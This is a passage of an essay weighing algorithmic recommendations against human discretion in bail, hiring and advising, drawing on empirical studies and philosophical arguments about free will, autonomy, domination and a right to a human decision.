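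The judges seem to have often jailed the wrong people. Among the defendants they released, 15.9 percent committed misconduct. The researchers estimate that the rate would have been 14.7 percent if the judges had released everybody, which implies that the jailed defendants were less risky on average than the released ones. But the gap is only 1.2 percentage points and the estimate has a standard error of 1 point, so the jailed defendants may not have been less risky.

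When the researchers weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, since judges may care more about violence than about missed court dates, 91 percent of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The judges also don't seem to have given up accuracy to treat racial groups more equally, because those who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to have smaller racial gaps in release. At least 87 percent of judges still did worse than the algorithm when the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the most favorable outcomes for the judges beyond that point.

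The setting limits how far the result applies. Judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video and generally lasted less than five minutes. They typically asked the defendant no questions. A judge who had spoken to the defendant might have learned something worth acting on.

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) found similar results at 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. According to a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, managers learned whether an applicant had scored in the highest, middle or lowest group, but could still hire whomever they wanted. Relying on the test increased new workers' average time in the job by about 15 percent. Among managers with similar applicants, those who more often appeared to go against the test made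 worse hires on average.

Frequent overrides by a manager are therefore a warning sign. This wasn't true of the judges, whose skill had no statistically significant relationship with how often they overrode the algorithm. The hiring result also depends on treating length of employment as the goal, so hiring an excellent worker who stayed only six months would appear to be a mistake.

### What people know that the system doesn't

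To find out what the better judges did differently, Angelova and colleagues classified judges as low-skill if they had at least a 90 percent probability of doing worse than the algorithm, and the rest as high-skill. The high-skill group is larger than the 10 percent of judges who beat the algorithm, so it probably includes some who don't. On average, though, their decisions led to 1.5 percentage points less misconduct than the algorithm's, while those of the low-skill judges led to 3.5 points more.

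Both groups treated the facts that the algorithm uses, such as prior arrests, in much the same way, and their release rates were nearly identical at every level of risk. The researchers then trained a model to predict each group's decisions from those facts alone. The predictions show what the judges would have done if they had followed their own habits. Both groups' predicted decisions were about equally good, and slightly worse than the algorithm's. The high-skill judges' real decisions were better than the predicted ones and the low-skill judges' were worse, so only the high-skill judges did better when something outside the algorithm's data made them depart from habit.

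The written report contained some of this extra information. Low-skill judges were less willing than high-skill judges to release people who had no telephone number or an out-of-state address, neither of which predicted misconduct particularly well. They were more willing to release people who were charged with violence against an adult, or for whom pretrial staff had noted an aggravating factor such as a threat to the community, even though those facts did predict misconduct.

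The groups also set different conditions for release. Low-skill judges were 9.9 percentage points more likely to set money bail for defendants with the same risk score, and did particularly badly when they set it. To predict whether a defendant will get out, a judge has to guess how much the defendant can pay, which the report doesn't include. High-skill judges were more likely to order supervision, drug or alcohol treatment, or no contact with a victim.

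Discretion also allowed noise, because low-skill judges seem to have reacted to news that had nothing to do with the defendant in front of them. After a low-skill judge heard a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime, the judge's release rate for unrelated defendants was 5.6 percentage points lower over the next four shifts. High-skill judges' rates barely changed. Across all judges, the drop was 10 points for non-white defendants and less than 1 point for white defendants. The misconduct rate among released defendants stayed about the same, so the added strictness put more people in jail with no detectable benefit to public safety.

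The researchers also surveyed 28 of the judges. High-skill judges said they gave less weight to race and more to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. Experience, gender, political party and a law degree didn't predict skill, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group. These findings are suggestive at best, because the researchers grouped the judges by their results and then looked for differences. But the high-skill judges' advantage is hard to explain unless they had useful information that the algorithm lacked, so the critic's premise about information is false for at least some people.

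College advisers may find out more, because they talk to the students. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, examined a randomized trial at Georgia State University. Advisers used software that flagged students at risk of falling behind, then chose how to respond. One adviser learned of a student's medical condition that the software had no record of. The condition ruled out long walks, so the adviser worked out a schedule with classrooms close together.

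After four years at Georgia State, students in the program had grade averages 0.16 points higher than students with ordinary advising, and had earned about six more credits. But the trial tested the whole program, including the software and the extra meetings, so it can't show how much the advisers' judgment contributed. Georgia State was also the only one of the eleven institutions in the trial where the program had significant benefits.

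Schechtman and colleagues therefore looked for signs that advisers used information missing from the administrative data. They paired students with nearly the same data and randomly swapped the two students' intervention records. If an intervention was related to a student's later results only through facts in the data, swapping should make no systematic difference. If swapping weakened the relationship, either the adviser had responded to something outside the data or the intervention itself had affected the results.

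Five of the 20 types of intervention passed this test. They accounted for 5,615 of 8,385 interventions, so Schechtman and colleagues estimate that about two-thirds were plausibly "expertly targeted". That figure includes every use of the five types, even any that an adviser chose out of routine.

Under a standard statistical assumption, passing the test is necessary for expertise, but it doesn't prove it. Students whose advisers recommended a schedule were more likely to return the next semester, but students who plan to return may be the ones who ask for a schedule. Three of the five types of intervention were associated with worse results, either because advisers spotted students in trouble or because they gave bad advice. Schechtman and colleagues prove that records of students' characteristics, interventions and results can't settle such questions by themselves, because different causes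 can produce the same data. The advisers' written comments support the more favorable interpretation, since they mention students' finances, personal circumstances and career goals.

The critic might reply that the college should record these facts and give them to the software. That would work for some of them, and Angelova and colleagues make a similar suggestion about the information that high-skill judges use. But somebody has to hear about the medical condition from the student and realize that it matters for the schedule. There is also no recommendation to override, because the software only flags students as at risk. It doesn't choose interventions, so the critic can't claim that it chooses them better than advisers do.

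### Whether people and AI do better together

*Complementarity* means that a person and a system together do better than either would alone. In the example with 1,000 cases, suppose people make 150 errors without the system and 120 with it, while the system alone makes 100. The system helps people, but the combination falls short of complementarity because the system makes fewer errors alone. An institution that compared its staff's results only with their earlier ones would conclude that the arrangement was a success.

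Experiments with generative AI show this pattern on average. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. They used Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two groups' average performance in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). If performance follows a bell curve, this means the average person with AI does better than about 70 percent of people without it. But people with AI did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35, 95 percent confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18).

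The second figure comes from only 171 effect sizes, because most experiments did not test the AI alone. Those that did may differ from the rest in other ways. Leaving out eight experiments with unusual results reduces the gap to −0.20. The benchmark is also slightly biased against the combination, because it uses the higher of the human and AI averages in each experiment. When people and AI are about equally good, which average is higher depends partly on luck.

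The pooled figures are a poor guide to any particular court or clinic for several reasons. Results varied greatly between experiments, and the tasks included creative work as well as decisions. The analysis converts results to standard deviations, so an improvement in speed counts the same as an equally large improvement in accuracy. It covers only peer-reviewed experiments in English and excludes simple predictive models of the kind that bail judges use. AI agents did nearly all of the searching, reading and data extraction. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check. A second AI agent found no incorrect numbers in its own sample of 30 papers, but different models can make the same mistakes.

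The result has been fairly stable over time. In 2024 the same three researchers combined 370 effect sizes, mostly from experiments with older, non-generative AI. They found g = 0.64 for people with AI compared with people alone, and −0.23 compared with the better of people alone and AI alone. The later estimate is −0.35, but its confidence interval includes −0.23, so the loss may not have grown.

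The negative figure shows that adding a person to a good system often reduces the system's performance, but it doesn't support automation in every case. In some experiments the person alone did better than the AI alone, and there the loss is a reason to remove the AI, since people may have followed its wrong advice. The average also doesn't separate people who rejected good advice from people who accepted bad advice, and only the first group made harmful overrides.

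AI helped people most when it was better than they were at the task, which was more common for decisions than for creative work. People and AI also did better together when they handled different parts of the task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these patterns as ideas to test in future experiments, because the studies differed in many other ways and their analysis tested many patterns without correcting for the number of tests. If the benefit of dividing up tasks is real, it fits the college advisers, who left the flagging to the software and did the rest themselves. A judge who reviews the same file as the algorithm and then second-guesses its ranking has much less to add.

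### Whether only the outcome counts

Whether the outcome is all that matters is an ethical question that the experiments and field studies can't answer. Someone could accept every number in the bail study and still think that a defendant should have a person decide their case, or that a judge should not have to act against their conscience.

The critic might treat such claims as outcomes too. If defendants trust a court more when a judge decides, for example, trust could be one of the court's goals. But a broader goal is harder to measure, and it is harder to show that the system serves it better. If the critic keeps the goal narrow enough to measure, it is less plausible that nothing else matters.

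Defenders of discretion also face a difficulty, because outcomes can matter a great deal even if other things matter too. Angelova and colleagues estimate that automating release decisions in the city they studied, at the judges' existing release rates, would prevent about 300 incidents of misconduct a year. Alternatively, they estimate that the city could release everyone, about 1,950 more people a year, and still have a lower misconduct rate than under the judges. Anyone who values the judges' discretion in itself has to explain why it justifies the extra misconduct or detention to the people who suffer it.

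## Free will, autonomy and the freedom to choose badly

One answer is that people who can't depart from a recommendation don't decide freely, and that freedom is worth some bad decisions. The argument from free will has two premises:

1. People act freely only if they could have done otherwise.
2. A system that corrects every departure from its recommendations leaves people unable to do otherwise.

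If both are true, people don't act freely in institutions that never let them depart from a recommendation. This objection doesn't apply to Kentucky's bail judges, who can override a recommendation with a few words on the phone.

### A system that steps in only when necessary

Suppose a court could put a device in a judge's brain that changes her mind only if she is about to make a decision the court considers wrong. She reads a file, concludes that the defendant should go home, and releases him. The court also considers release the right decision, so the device does nothing. She couldn't have decided to set bail, but she released him for her own reasons, just as she would have without the device.

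In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt (1969) imagines a man called Black who wants Jones to perform a certain action. Black waits until Jones is about to make up his mind and intervenes only if Jones is going to choose something else, using whatever would guarantee the result, such as a threat, hypnosis or direct manipulation of Jones's brain. Jones chooses what Black wants for his own reasons, so Black does nothing. Frankfurt concludes that Jones is exactly as responsible as he would have been without Black, because his lack of an alternative played no part in why he acted. Frankfurt adds that a programmed machine could take Black's place.

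Frankfurt was attacking the *principle of alternate possibilities*, which holds that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. The argument above is about freedom rather than responsibility, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) connects the two with the principle that people are responsible only for what they do freely. If that principle is true and Jones is responsible, he acted freely even though he could not have done otherwise, and the argument's first premise is false.

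A defender of the premise can keep it by giving up the connecting principle and saying that Jones is responsible but not free. But then a judge who lost this kind of freedom would still deserve the same praise and blame for her decisions, which makes it harder to see why defendants should bear extra risks to preserve that freedom.

### What Jones could still have done

One reply to Frankfurt is that Jones did have a small alternative. He could have failed to perform the action on his own, in which case Black would have made him do it. The philosopher John Martin Fischer calls such alternatives *flickers of freedom* and thinks they are too slight to matter, because in them Jones doesn't do anything but has something done to him by Black. Defenders of flickers reply that not choosing on one's own is still a way of doing otherwise, or that the flicker matters because it is a sign that nothing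 determined Jones's choice.

The argument from free will has a problem whether or not flickers are enough for freedom. If they are, the judge with the device has one too, so the second premise is false. If they aren't, Frankfurt's case still counts against the first premise.

Robert Kane and David Widerker raised a more serious problem. Black needs some sign of what Jones is going to choose. Frankfurt suggests a twitch that has always appeared on Jones's face before he chose one option and never before he chose the other. If the sign guarantees the choice, something had settled it before Jones made it, and people who think that determined choices aren't free won't agree that he is responsible. If it doesn't, Jones can still choose differently after Black has seen the sign and decided not to act, so he has a real alternative. Either way, Frankfurt lacks a case in which Jones is clearly responsible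 and has no alternative.

Derk Pereboom tried to describe a case in which someone is responsible for a choice even though he couldn't have chosen otherwise. Joe is thinking about claiming an illegal tax deduction. He could decide against it only if a strong moral reason occurred to him, and nothing determines whether one will. Even then he might cheat. A neuroscientist has implanted a device that will make Joe cheat if it detects such a reason. None occurs to him, and he cheats without the device's help. He seems responsible, although he couldn't have chosen honesty without first setting off the device. Critics have objected to this case, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the debate has produced little consensus.

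The first premise may therefore hold. The second is doubtful for any realistic system, because software in a court has no access to a judge's brain. It could predict her decisions from her earlier ones, but if the predictions were right 95 percent of the time, she could set bail in some of the remaining cases before the system had done anything to stop her. To catch every such decision, the system would have to wait until she had made it and then change the order. She would then have decided otherwise, even though the defendant is released.

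John Locke imagined a man who wakes up in a locked room with someone he has longed to see, and who gladly stays. The man can't leave, but he can decide to leave and try the door. If a system rewrites a judge's bail orders, she can likewise still decide on bail, but she no longer controls it. Whether she should have that control is a question about the authority of judges, which we can't answer with a theory of free will.

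Philosophers who accept the principle of alternate possibilities usually don't apply it to every decision. Martin Luther refused to recant and said, according to tradition, that he could do no other. On the usual view, he was still responsible if his character came partly from earlier choices in which he did have alternatives. So people need real alternatives only at some points in their lives, and a judge has plenty outside the courtroom. A system that corrected all of someone's choices from childhood onward would leave that person with none.

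### Erratic choices and luck

Some defenders of free will hold that a choice is free only if nothing before it determined it. The *luck objection* is that a person may have no more control over an undetermined choice than over a determined one. An erratic judge's decisions may therefore be no freer for being unpredictable.

In *Free Will Remains a Mystery* (2000), Peter van Inwagen imagines Alice, who must choose between lying and telling the truth. She tells the truth, and God then returns the universe to the moment before her choice a thousand times. If the choice is undetermined, she might lie in about half of the replays. Her character, memories and reasons are the same each time, so nothing about her explains why she tells the truth in some replays and lies in others. If a bail judge's choice were undetermined in the same way, whether a defendant spent the night in jail could depend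 on something other than the case file and the judge's values.

Kane answers that an undetermined choice can still be a person's own if she is torn between reasons. In his example, a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting sees an assault in an alley. She has reasons both to help and to hurry on, and in Kane's account she is trying to make both choices at once. Whichever effort succeeds, she does something she was trying to do, for reasons she accepts. Critics reply that luck still determines which effort succeeds.

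Kane's answer doesn't help a judge who flips a coin, because the coin landing on tails isn't an attempt by the judge to act on a reason. She may have freely chosen to flip it, but the result doesn't make her any freer. Predictable choices can also be free. An ordinary person who turns down money to torture someone would refuse every time the situation was replayed, and most people wouldn't admire the refusal any less for being predictable.

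### Freedom as responding to reasons

Fischer and Mark Ravizza (1998) developed a theory of responsibility that requires neither alternatives nor chance. They illustrate two kinds of control with Sally, a learner driver who steers right in a car with dual controls. Her instructor doesn't intervene, but would have turned the car right if she had tried to go anywhere else. Sally lacks *regulative control*, which requires alternatives, but she has *guidance control*, because her own steering turns the car right.

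Guidance control depends on how the person reaches the decision. For Fischer and Ravizza, the process must be *responsive to reasons*, meaning that the person, deciding in the same way, would recognize good reasons to act differently and would act on at least some of them. The process must also be the person's own, not one installed by a neurosurgeon. For example, suppose a judge released a defendant but, deciding in the same way, would have set bail if she had read that the defendant had threatened a witness. Her decision was responsive to that reason.

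A judge can have slack and still fail this test. If she always follows the risk label without reading the rest of the file, she isn't responding to anything the label leaves out. The judge who flips a coin also fails, since the decision would have been the same whatever the police report contained. But the judge with the idle device passes, although she has no slack.

Fischer and Ravizza's theory therefore gives institutions more reason to protect people's ability to notice and weigh reasons than to give them slack. To use that ability, people may need more time with the file or a conversation with the person affected. Slack helps someone who has a good reason but can't prove it, though it doesn't make someone who has no reason any freer. People who know that a system will correct their mistakes might also stop weighing reasons, but whether they do is an empirical question. If they did, they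 would have less guidance control even if the system never had to correct anything.

### Choosing one's own life

Someone can agree that Jones acts freely and still object to Black's plan, because Black has no right to control Jones's decisions. This objection is about autonomy, which means governing one's own life.

In chapter 3 of *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argues that people should choose their own plan of life. Someone who lets others choose needs only the ability to imitate, while choosing for oneself takes observation, judgment and self-control. Mill thinks these abilities, like muscles, improve only with use. He also thinks a person's own way of living is best because it is their own, and that society benefits from different "experiments of living". He imagines machines in human form that could build houses, fight battles and try legal cases, and concludes that replacing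 people with them would be a considerable loss.

These are reasons to give people room for mistakes, but they don't apply equally to every decision. If people need to practice judgment, for example, they could do so on some decisions while a system handled others.

Joseph Raz argues in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that autonomy requires an adequate range of options. He imagines a man trapped in a pit who has enough food but can choose only such things as when to eat and sleep, and a woman on an island where a fierce animal hunts her, so her every choice is about staying alive. Both make many choices, but neither leads an autonomous life. A system that let people reject its advice on trivial matters but corrected them on everything important would put them in a position much like the man's.

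Raz doesn't think bad options are valuable, however. In his view, autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue worthwhile things. He still opposes coercing people who harm nobody, partly because coercion tends to remove good options along with bad ones, as prison does. A system that blocked only bad choices would largely avoid this, so the objection weakens as systems become more precise. Raz's other reason, that coercion and manipulation subject one person's will to another's, would still apply.

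Jeremy Waldron defends the freedom to choose badly most directly, in *A Right to Do Wrong* (1981). A lottery winner who spends everything on racehorses and champagne, while refusing to give to a desperately deserving cause, may be acting wrongly. Others can criticize the winner but aren't entitled to take over the spending. For Waldron, having a right to do something means that others may not interfere, even if the action is morally wrong. If rights covered only permissible actions, they would leave out many of the decisions that matter most to people's sense of who they are.

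Such a right resembles slack, since people keep it without having to show that they are choosing well. It also covers some choices that affect other people, such as Waldron's examples of supporting and voting for a racist party. Every adult citizen has the same vote, and lottery winners are spending their own money. A judge, by contrast, has power over bail because of her office, and she has it to do a job for other people.

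### Protecting people from their own choices

Sarah Conly rejects much of this in *Against Autonomy* (2013). She argues that people regularly fail to reach their own goals because of predictable errors in reasoning, such as giving too little weight to the distant future. She concludes that the state may force them to act differently if the measure serves their long-term goals, works, does more good than harm, and is the most efficient option. Conly thinks a ban on cigarettes can meet these conditions, since smokers generally want long and healthy lives.

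Sunstein, who co-wrote *Noise*, usually prefers gentler measures. In *Nudge* (2008), he and Richard Thaler recommend steering people toward better choices while leaving other options open, for example by enrolling employees in a pension plan unless they opt out. Conly would take away people's freedom to choose badly in some decisions about their own lives, while Thaler and Sunstein would preserve that freedom and expect most people not to use it.

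*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) objects even to the gentler approach. Some employees stay in the default pension plan because they never consider leaving, and they regain their full choice only by making the effort to think about the form. That effort is trivial for one form, but it could add up over many such choices. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* imagines a system with data showing that someone eats sensibly all day but stops doing so at 10 p.m. The system keeps every dish on the menu but changes how the choice is presented, so that the person is more likely to eat as they would if thinking clearly. The essay then extends the idea to cars, insurance, medical treatment and careers. Although no option would have been removed, the person would have to resist many small pushes to run their own life.

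*Algorithms, Agency, and Respect for Persons* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2020) calls paternalism an affront to autonomy because it replaces a person's agency out of distrust. Conly could answer that accurate distrust isn't insulting. But being right about people's weaknesses doesn't by itself give anyone authority over them. A woman who is better with money than her neighbor has no right to manage his bank account. A democratic state may have authority that she lacks, but it is harder to say the same of a company whose software steers its customers.

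Conly's approach also assumes that people have goals that somebody can check their choices against. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, points out that people often make the biggest decisions about life and work before they know what they want, and that the choice may change what they value. Ji borrows Edna Ullmann-Margalit's distinction between *opting*, where a person confronts such a decision as their own, and *drifting*, where they enter a new life through inertia or procedure. Someone who drifts may end up satisfied, so satisfaction is a poor test of whether they chose.

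A person's existing preferences can also mislead. *Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility* describes an employee who has little chance of promotion and decides that management jobs are unattractive. A system that inferred her goals from her preferences would steer her away from jobs she might have wanted. *Positive Alignment* (2026) raises the further problem of who has the standing to define flourishing when an AI system's assessment conflicts with a person's preferences. Conly's case is therefore fairly strong for smokers who want to quit, but weak for people deciding whom to marry or whether to change careers.

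### When the decision is about someone else

Many choices about one's own life also put other people at risk. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) discusses the idea that humans drive so much worse than machines that they should never drive, even if they like the freedom. A driver's wish to be in control deserves some weight, but driving also endangers pedestrians, who don't share the driver's enjoyment.

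A judge's bail decision mostly affects someone else. As Rubel and colleagues put it, autonomy supports moral claims only when people use it in ways compatible with others' reasonable interests. In chapter 5 of *On Liberty*, Mill denies that people should be free to do as they like when acting for someone else, and says the state must keep "vigilant control" over any power it allows one person to have over another. He was discussing power within families, but the principle applies to judges at least as well.

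The arguments of Mill, Raz and Waldron can support a professional's discretion indirectly. If a hospital's system recommends surgery but the patient would rather live with the condition, the doctor needs permission to override the system so that the patient's choice can prevail. A caseworker might need to depart from a housing recommendation because a family wants to stay near a child's school. These overrides serve the autonomy of the people affected, so they don't entitle the doctor or the caseworker to follow their own preferences.

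Another argument for slack might appeal to freedom from domination. *Freedom, Agency, and Information Technology*, also by Rubel, Castro and Pham, describes a woman who may vote only with her husband's permission. He gives it, so nobody interferes with her, but her vote depends on his goodwill. In Philip Pettit's *republican* theory of freedom, she is unfree because he has arbitrary power over her. This theory explains what is wrong with Black, who dominates Jones without ever interfering with him.

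The philosopher John Danaher applies the idea to algorithms in *Freedom in an Age of Algocracy* (2020). According to downes.ca's summary, "algocratic micro-domination" means that people have to live within limits set by a system to avoid interference. Danaher thinks that algorithms can also increase freedom, for instance by reducing an overwhelming number of choices or by making some decisions for people.

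But republicans object to arbitrary power, and interference doesn't always involve it. In an example from *Digital Domination* (2025), interfering with an alcoholic's choices doesn't unjustly infringe his freedom, because it protects his ability to choose sobriety. The husband resembles a judge with wide discretion more than a court that corrects its judges' orders under published rules. If the judge can jail a defendant without showing that it does any good, his liberty depends partly on her goodwill. Statutes and appeals limit her power more than anything limits the husband's, but anyone who opposes domination has a reason to limit it further.

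### Algocracy and the public

Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, defends human participation in government on behalf of the public. *Algocracy* is his name for government organized around computer algorithms, which structure and constrain how people take part in decisions. He models the threat on David Estlund's argument about *epistocracy*, or rule by those who know best:

1. Public decisions have better and worse outcomes, whatever procedure produces them, and their legitimacy depends on those outcomes.
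2. Some people know better than others which decisions lead to the better outcomes.
3. Decisions are therefore more likely to be legitimate if those people have the authority to make them.

If algorithms are better than people at finding the right outcomes, similar reasoning would give authority to algorithms. This is close to the critic's argument against overrides, applied to government as a whole.

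Danaher replies that legitimacy depends on procedures as well as outcomes. Inhumane treatment of witnesses would be wrong even if it led to more accurate verdicts, but a respectful procedure that led to clearly bad decisions would also be hard to justify. He worries most about *opacity*, because people who can't understand the basis for a decision can't properly take part in it. He thinks it would be morally undesirable to resist algorithmic government and difficult to accommodate it satisfactorily.

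*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* replies that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of obligations to the public. On both views, an official who overrides an opaque algorithm and can't say why would raise the same problem as the algorithm. Danaher's argument therefore supports human decisions that the public can understand, which is a reason to allow discretion but also to demand explanations from those who use it.

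### Conscience and answerability

Officials still have moral claims of their own. A judge who thinks jailing people before trial is unjust may find it intolerable to sign a detention order. If she simply followed the algorithm's recommendations, she might gradually stop asking whether the orders she signed were just. MIT Sloan Management Review published a warning that people may come to treat what is right as merely the "correct" result of a calculation.

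A clerk has a claim of conscience not to take part in what she thinks is wrong, but this doesn't give her a claim to control the result. She could record her disagreement, hand the case to a colleague or, as a last resort, resign, and none of these requires the power to decide the case as she likes. An institution that takes conscience seriously should make it easy to hand a case to a colleague, since a clerk who can object only by resigning has little protection.

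Officials should also be able to answer for what they do, and Frankfurt's account of responsibility helps show when they can. He proposes that people aren't responsible for an action if they did it *only* because they couldn't have done otherwise. Suppose an office threatens clerks with a ruinous penalty for any override, and the system recommends stopping a family's benefits. One clerk stops the payments because she has already concluded that the family doesn't qualify. Another believes the family qualifies but stops the payments out of fear. By Frankfurt's principle, the first clerk is responsible, even though she would have given in to the threat if she had disagreed, and the second isn't. A ban on overrides therefore doesn't excuse everybody who works under it.

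Rubel and colleagues describe another way to avoid responsibility, *agency laundering*, in which people distance themselves from a morally suspect action by attributing the decision to an algorithm. Public schools in Washington, D.C., used a system called IMPACT to assess teachers, and in 2010 they fired those with roughly the lowest 2 percent of scores. A large part of each score was an estimate of how much the teacher had contributed to students' test results. The American Statistical Association warns that rankings based on such estimates are unstable, and that most studies attribute only about 1 to 14 percent of the variation in test scores to teachers. An official who told a fired teacher that the algorithm had made the decision would be hiding decisions that people made, such as adopting the system and treating a low score as grounds for dismissal.

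Answerability is a reason to have an identifiable person make the decision, with enough time and authority to judge the case. It also restricts how that person may decide. A defendant who asks why he is in jail should hear a reason, and a judge who flipped a coin can't give one. The clerk who spared a family but can't explain why is in a better position, because she may have responded to something real. But if another family asks why she didn't spare them, she can't give a useful answer.

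## What is owed to the person the decision is about

Catherine Taylor of Arkansas could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The error was discovered only when one person took the trouble to look into the result. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) takes the story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil and treats it as perhaps the most powerful reason to think people have a right to a decision by a human.

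Many governments have endorsed such a right, at least in guidelines. *The right to human decision* (2026) lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay. But Taylor's story doesn't establish the right by itself, because the check got her case wrong and she may only have had a claim to a correct decision. A right to a human decision needs a justification that would still hold if the machine made fewer mistakes than people.

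### Judging the case on its own merits

In *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022), Reuben Binns appeals to *individual justice*, the idea that each case deserves to be assessed on its own merits, without generalizing from earlier ones. Predictive systems generalize from earlier cases, so Binns thinks individual justice needs human judgment. Eric Loomis similarly complained to the Wisconsin Supreme Court, after a judge used a risk score in sentencing him, that the score relied partly on statistics about other people. As Solove and Matsumi recount in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2024), the court replied that the score merely gave the judge more complete information.

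People generalize too, and Huq points out that a designer can give a machine facts about the individual, while an official can rely on statistics. He takes the complaint about generalizing more seriously when the state has to establish what somebody did. In an example he adapts from the philosopher Martin Smith, a laptop's screen is blue nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes it is blue now because it usually is. A friend walks past, and it looks blue to her. If the screen was in fact another color, the owner was unlucky, but the friend's mistake would suggest a problem with her eyesight.

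Suppose a benefits office accuses a claimant of hiding income. Its evidence could be a payslip, or a statistic that nine out of ten people with similar records hide income. The statistic would be the same if she had been honest. Huq accepts that penalties based on such statistics don't deter people, but says that deterrence is the state's interest, so the claimant can't complain. She does seem to have a complaint, though, because if she faces the same penalty whether or not she was honest, she can't avoid it by being honest. Her claim is to evidence that depends on what she did, rather than to a human decision-maker, since a machine can also read a payslip.

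Individual justice also conflicts with strict rules, no matter who applies them. A speed limit leaves a police officer no more room than a camera to consider whether the driver was careful. Binns's argument is therefore strongest where the law sets a standard and leaves an official to apply it.

### Giving reasons and hearing them

Taylor knew something that was missing from the background check, and she needed somebody to listen. Huq doubts that a general right to human review would help people like her overall. Claimants who were correctly refused would ask for reviews too, some with false stories, and reviewers have no easy way to tell them from those who were wrongly refused. He expects wealth, education and social class to be better predictors of who appeals than the strength of the case. If the agency's data are bad, he would rather fix them for everyone. He thinks we should ask whether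 the system that classified Taylor was flawed, since even criminal courts tolerate some wrongful convictions.

That comparison partly undermines his argument. Most people accept that courts will sometimes convict the innocent, but they would be appalled if a court learned that a man was innocent and kept him in prison because its verdicts were accurate on the whole. Once somebody knows that Taylor's record contains an error, leaving it uncorrected wrongs her further. She is therefore owed a working way to get errors about her corrected. For now that often means a person, though it could be a system that accepts new evidence.

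A refused claimant may also want to know why. Huq replies that officials often give no reasons, as when the US Supreme Court declines to hear a case. He adds that a machine's designers built their reasons into it when they chose its data and its goal. But those reasons explain why the agency uses the system, and Taylor wanted to know why it had turned her down.

Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, argues that good judges often don't give an *aligned explanation*, one that matches how they really reached the decision. Defenders of human decisions want such explanations, and modern machine-learning systems are often too opaque to provide them. But even good judges are sometimes uncertain what they ought to do when they know all the facts, which Cox calls *normative uncertainty*. She argues that if they respond to it rationally, their opinions generally won't reflect how they decided.

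Suppose a judge has to decide whether a claimant who missed a deadline loses her benefits. The judge thinks there is a 60 percent chance that fairness requires enforcing the deadline and a 40 percent chance that it requires an exception. Paying the claimant does 1 unit of harm if the deadline should be enforced, while refusing her does 10 units if she should get an exception. The expected harm is 0.6 units (0.6 × 1) for paying and 4 units (0.4 × 10) for refusing, so the judge rules for the claimant. The judge's written opinion will probably argue that fairness requires an exception, although the judge thinks it more likely that it doesn't.

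Judges are free to publish their doubts, so Cox's argument counts only against the way they usually write. But it means that claimants can't assume they will get an honest account of a decision just because a person made it.

### Dignity and mercy

Some people feel that a machine's judgment offends their dignity by treating them as objects. Huq is wary of appeals to dignity, partly because the word is vague. He cites a 2011 survey that found US Supreme Court justices using it in five different senses. He also thinks a human decision can be more humiliating. In a busy benefits office, a stranger with power over a claimant may go through her failings in a few minutes and may simply dislike her. She might prefer a machine that doesn't judge her character. This doesn't answer someone who believes that only another person can show respect. But a hurried official shows little respect, so dignity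 seems to support privacy and courtesy more clearly than it supports human judgment.

Huq defines mercy as an official's choice to soften a consequence that the law would otherwise impose. He argues that it can't ground a right to a human decision because nobody is entitled to mercy. But people can have a right to a procedure without a right to a particular result. Many people have a right to appeal, for example, without having a right to win. A defendant could likewise claim a right to a legal system in which mercy is possible. That system might still let machines make the initial decisions, since Huq notes that officials can sometimes show mercy afterwards, much as a governor can pardon someone after a conviction.

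Re and Solow-Niederman call discretionary moral judgment *equitable justice* and contrast it with *codified justice*, which favors standardization. They expect AI judges to push courts toward codified justice and also to benefit from the shift. If they are right, the public may gradually stop expecting mercy, which would reduce demand for human judges to provide it.

### Someone who could stand in your place

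In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) defend human judgment on a ground that would hold even if machines became more accurate, which they call *role-reversibility*. They argue that in a democracy, the people who make decisions should be vulnerable to decisions of the same kind. A juror could one day be a defendant, and judging with that in mind makes the verdict a form of self-rule. On their view, the legal system will not be ready for robot judges until robots can also be put on trial.

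In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) add that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle. A programmer could write code that reduces sentences for young or sick defendants. On their view this presumably wouldn't be mercy, because nobody who might have been in the defendant's place chose to spare him. But his sentence would be just as short as if a judge had reduced it, so they need to explain what he has lost.

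Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* that role-reversibility matters because of the ends it serves, and that a system with AI judges might achieve those ends in other ways. If one of those ends is to stop people from imposing burdens they will never have to bear, legislators go some way toward achieving it when they adopt an algorithm that will also judge them.

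Role-reversibility fits jurors better than it fits many officials. A judge could face charges and need bail, but a judge with a good salary is unlikely to stay in jail for lack of bail money, as Keith White did. Role-reversibility also doesn't support slack, since a juror who might trade places with the defendant can still follow strict instructions.

### A right to a better decision

Huq concludes that none of these grounds supports a general right to a human decision. He instead proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", one that predicts accurately and respects due process, privacy and equality. He has in mind decisions that agencies make in large numbers and with plenty of past data, such as welfare and bail decisions. He doesn't think machines are ready for decisions with a moral component.

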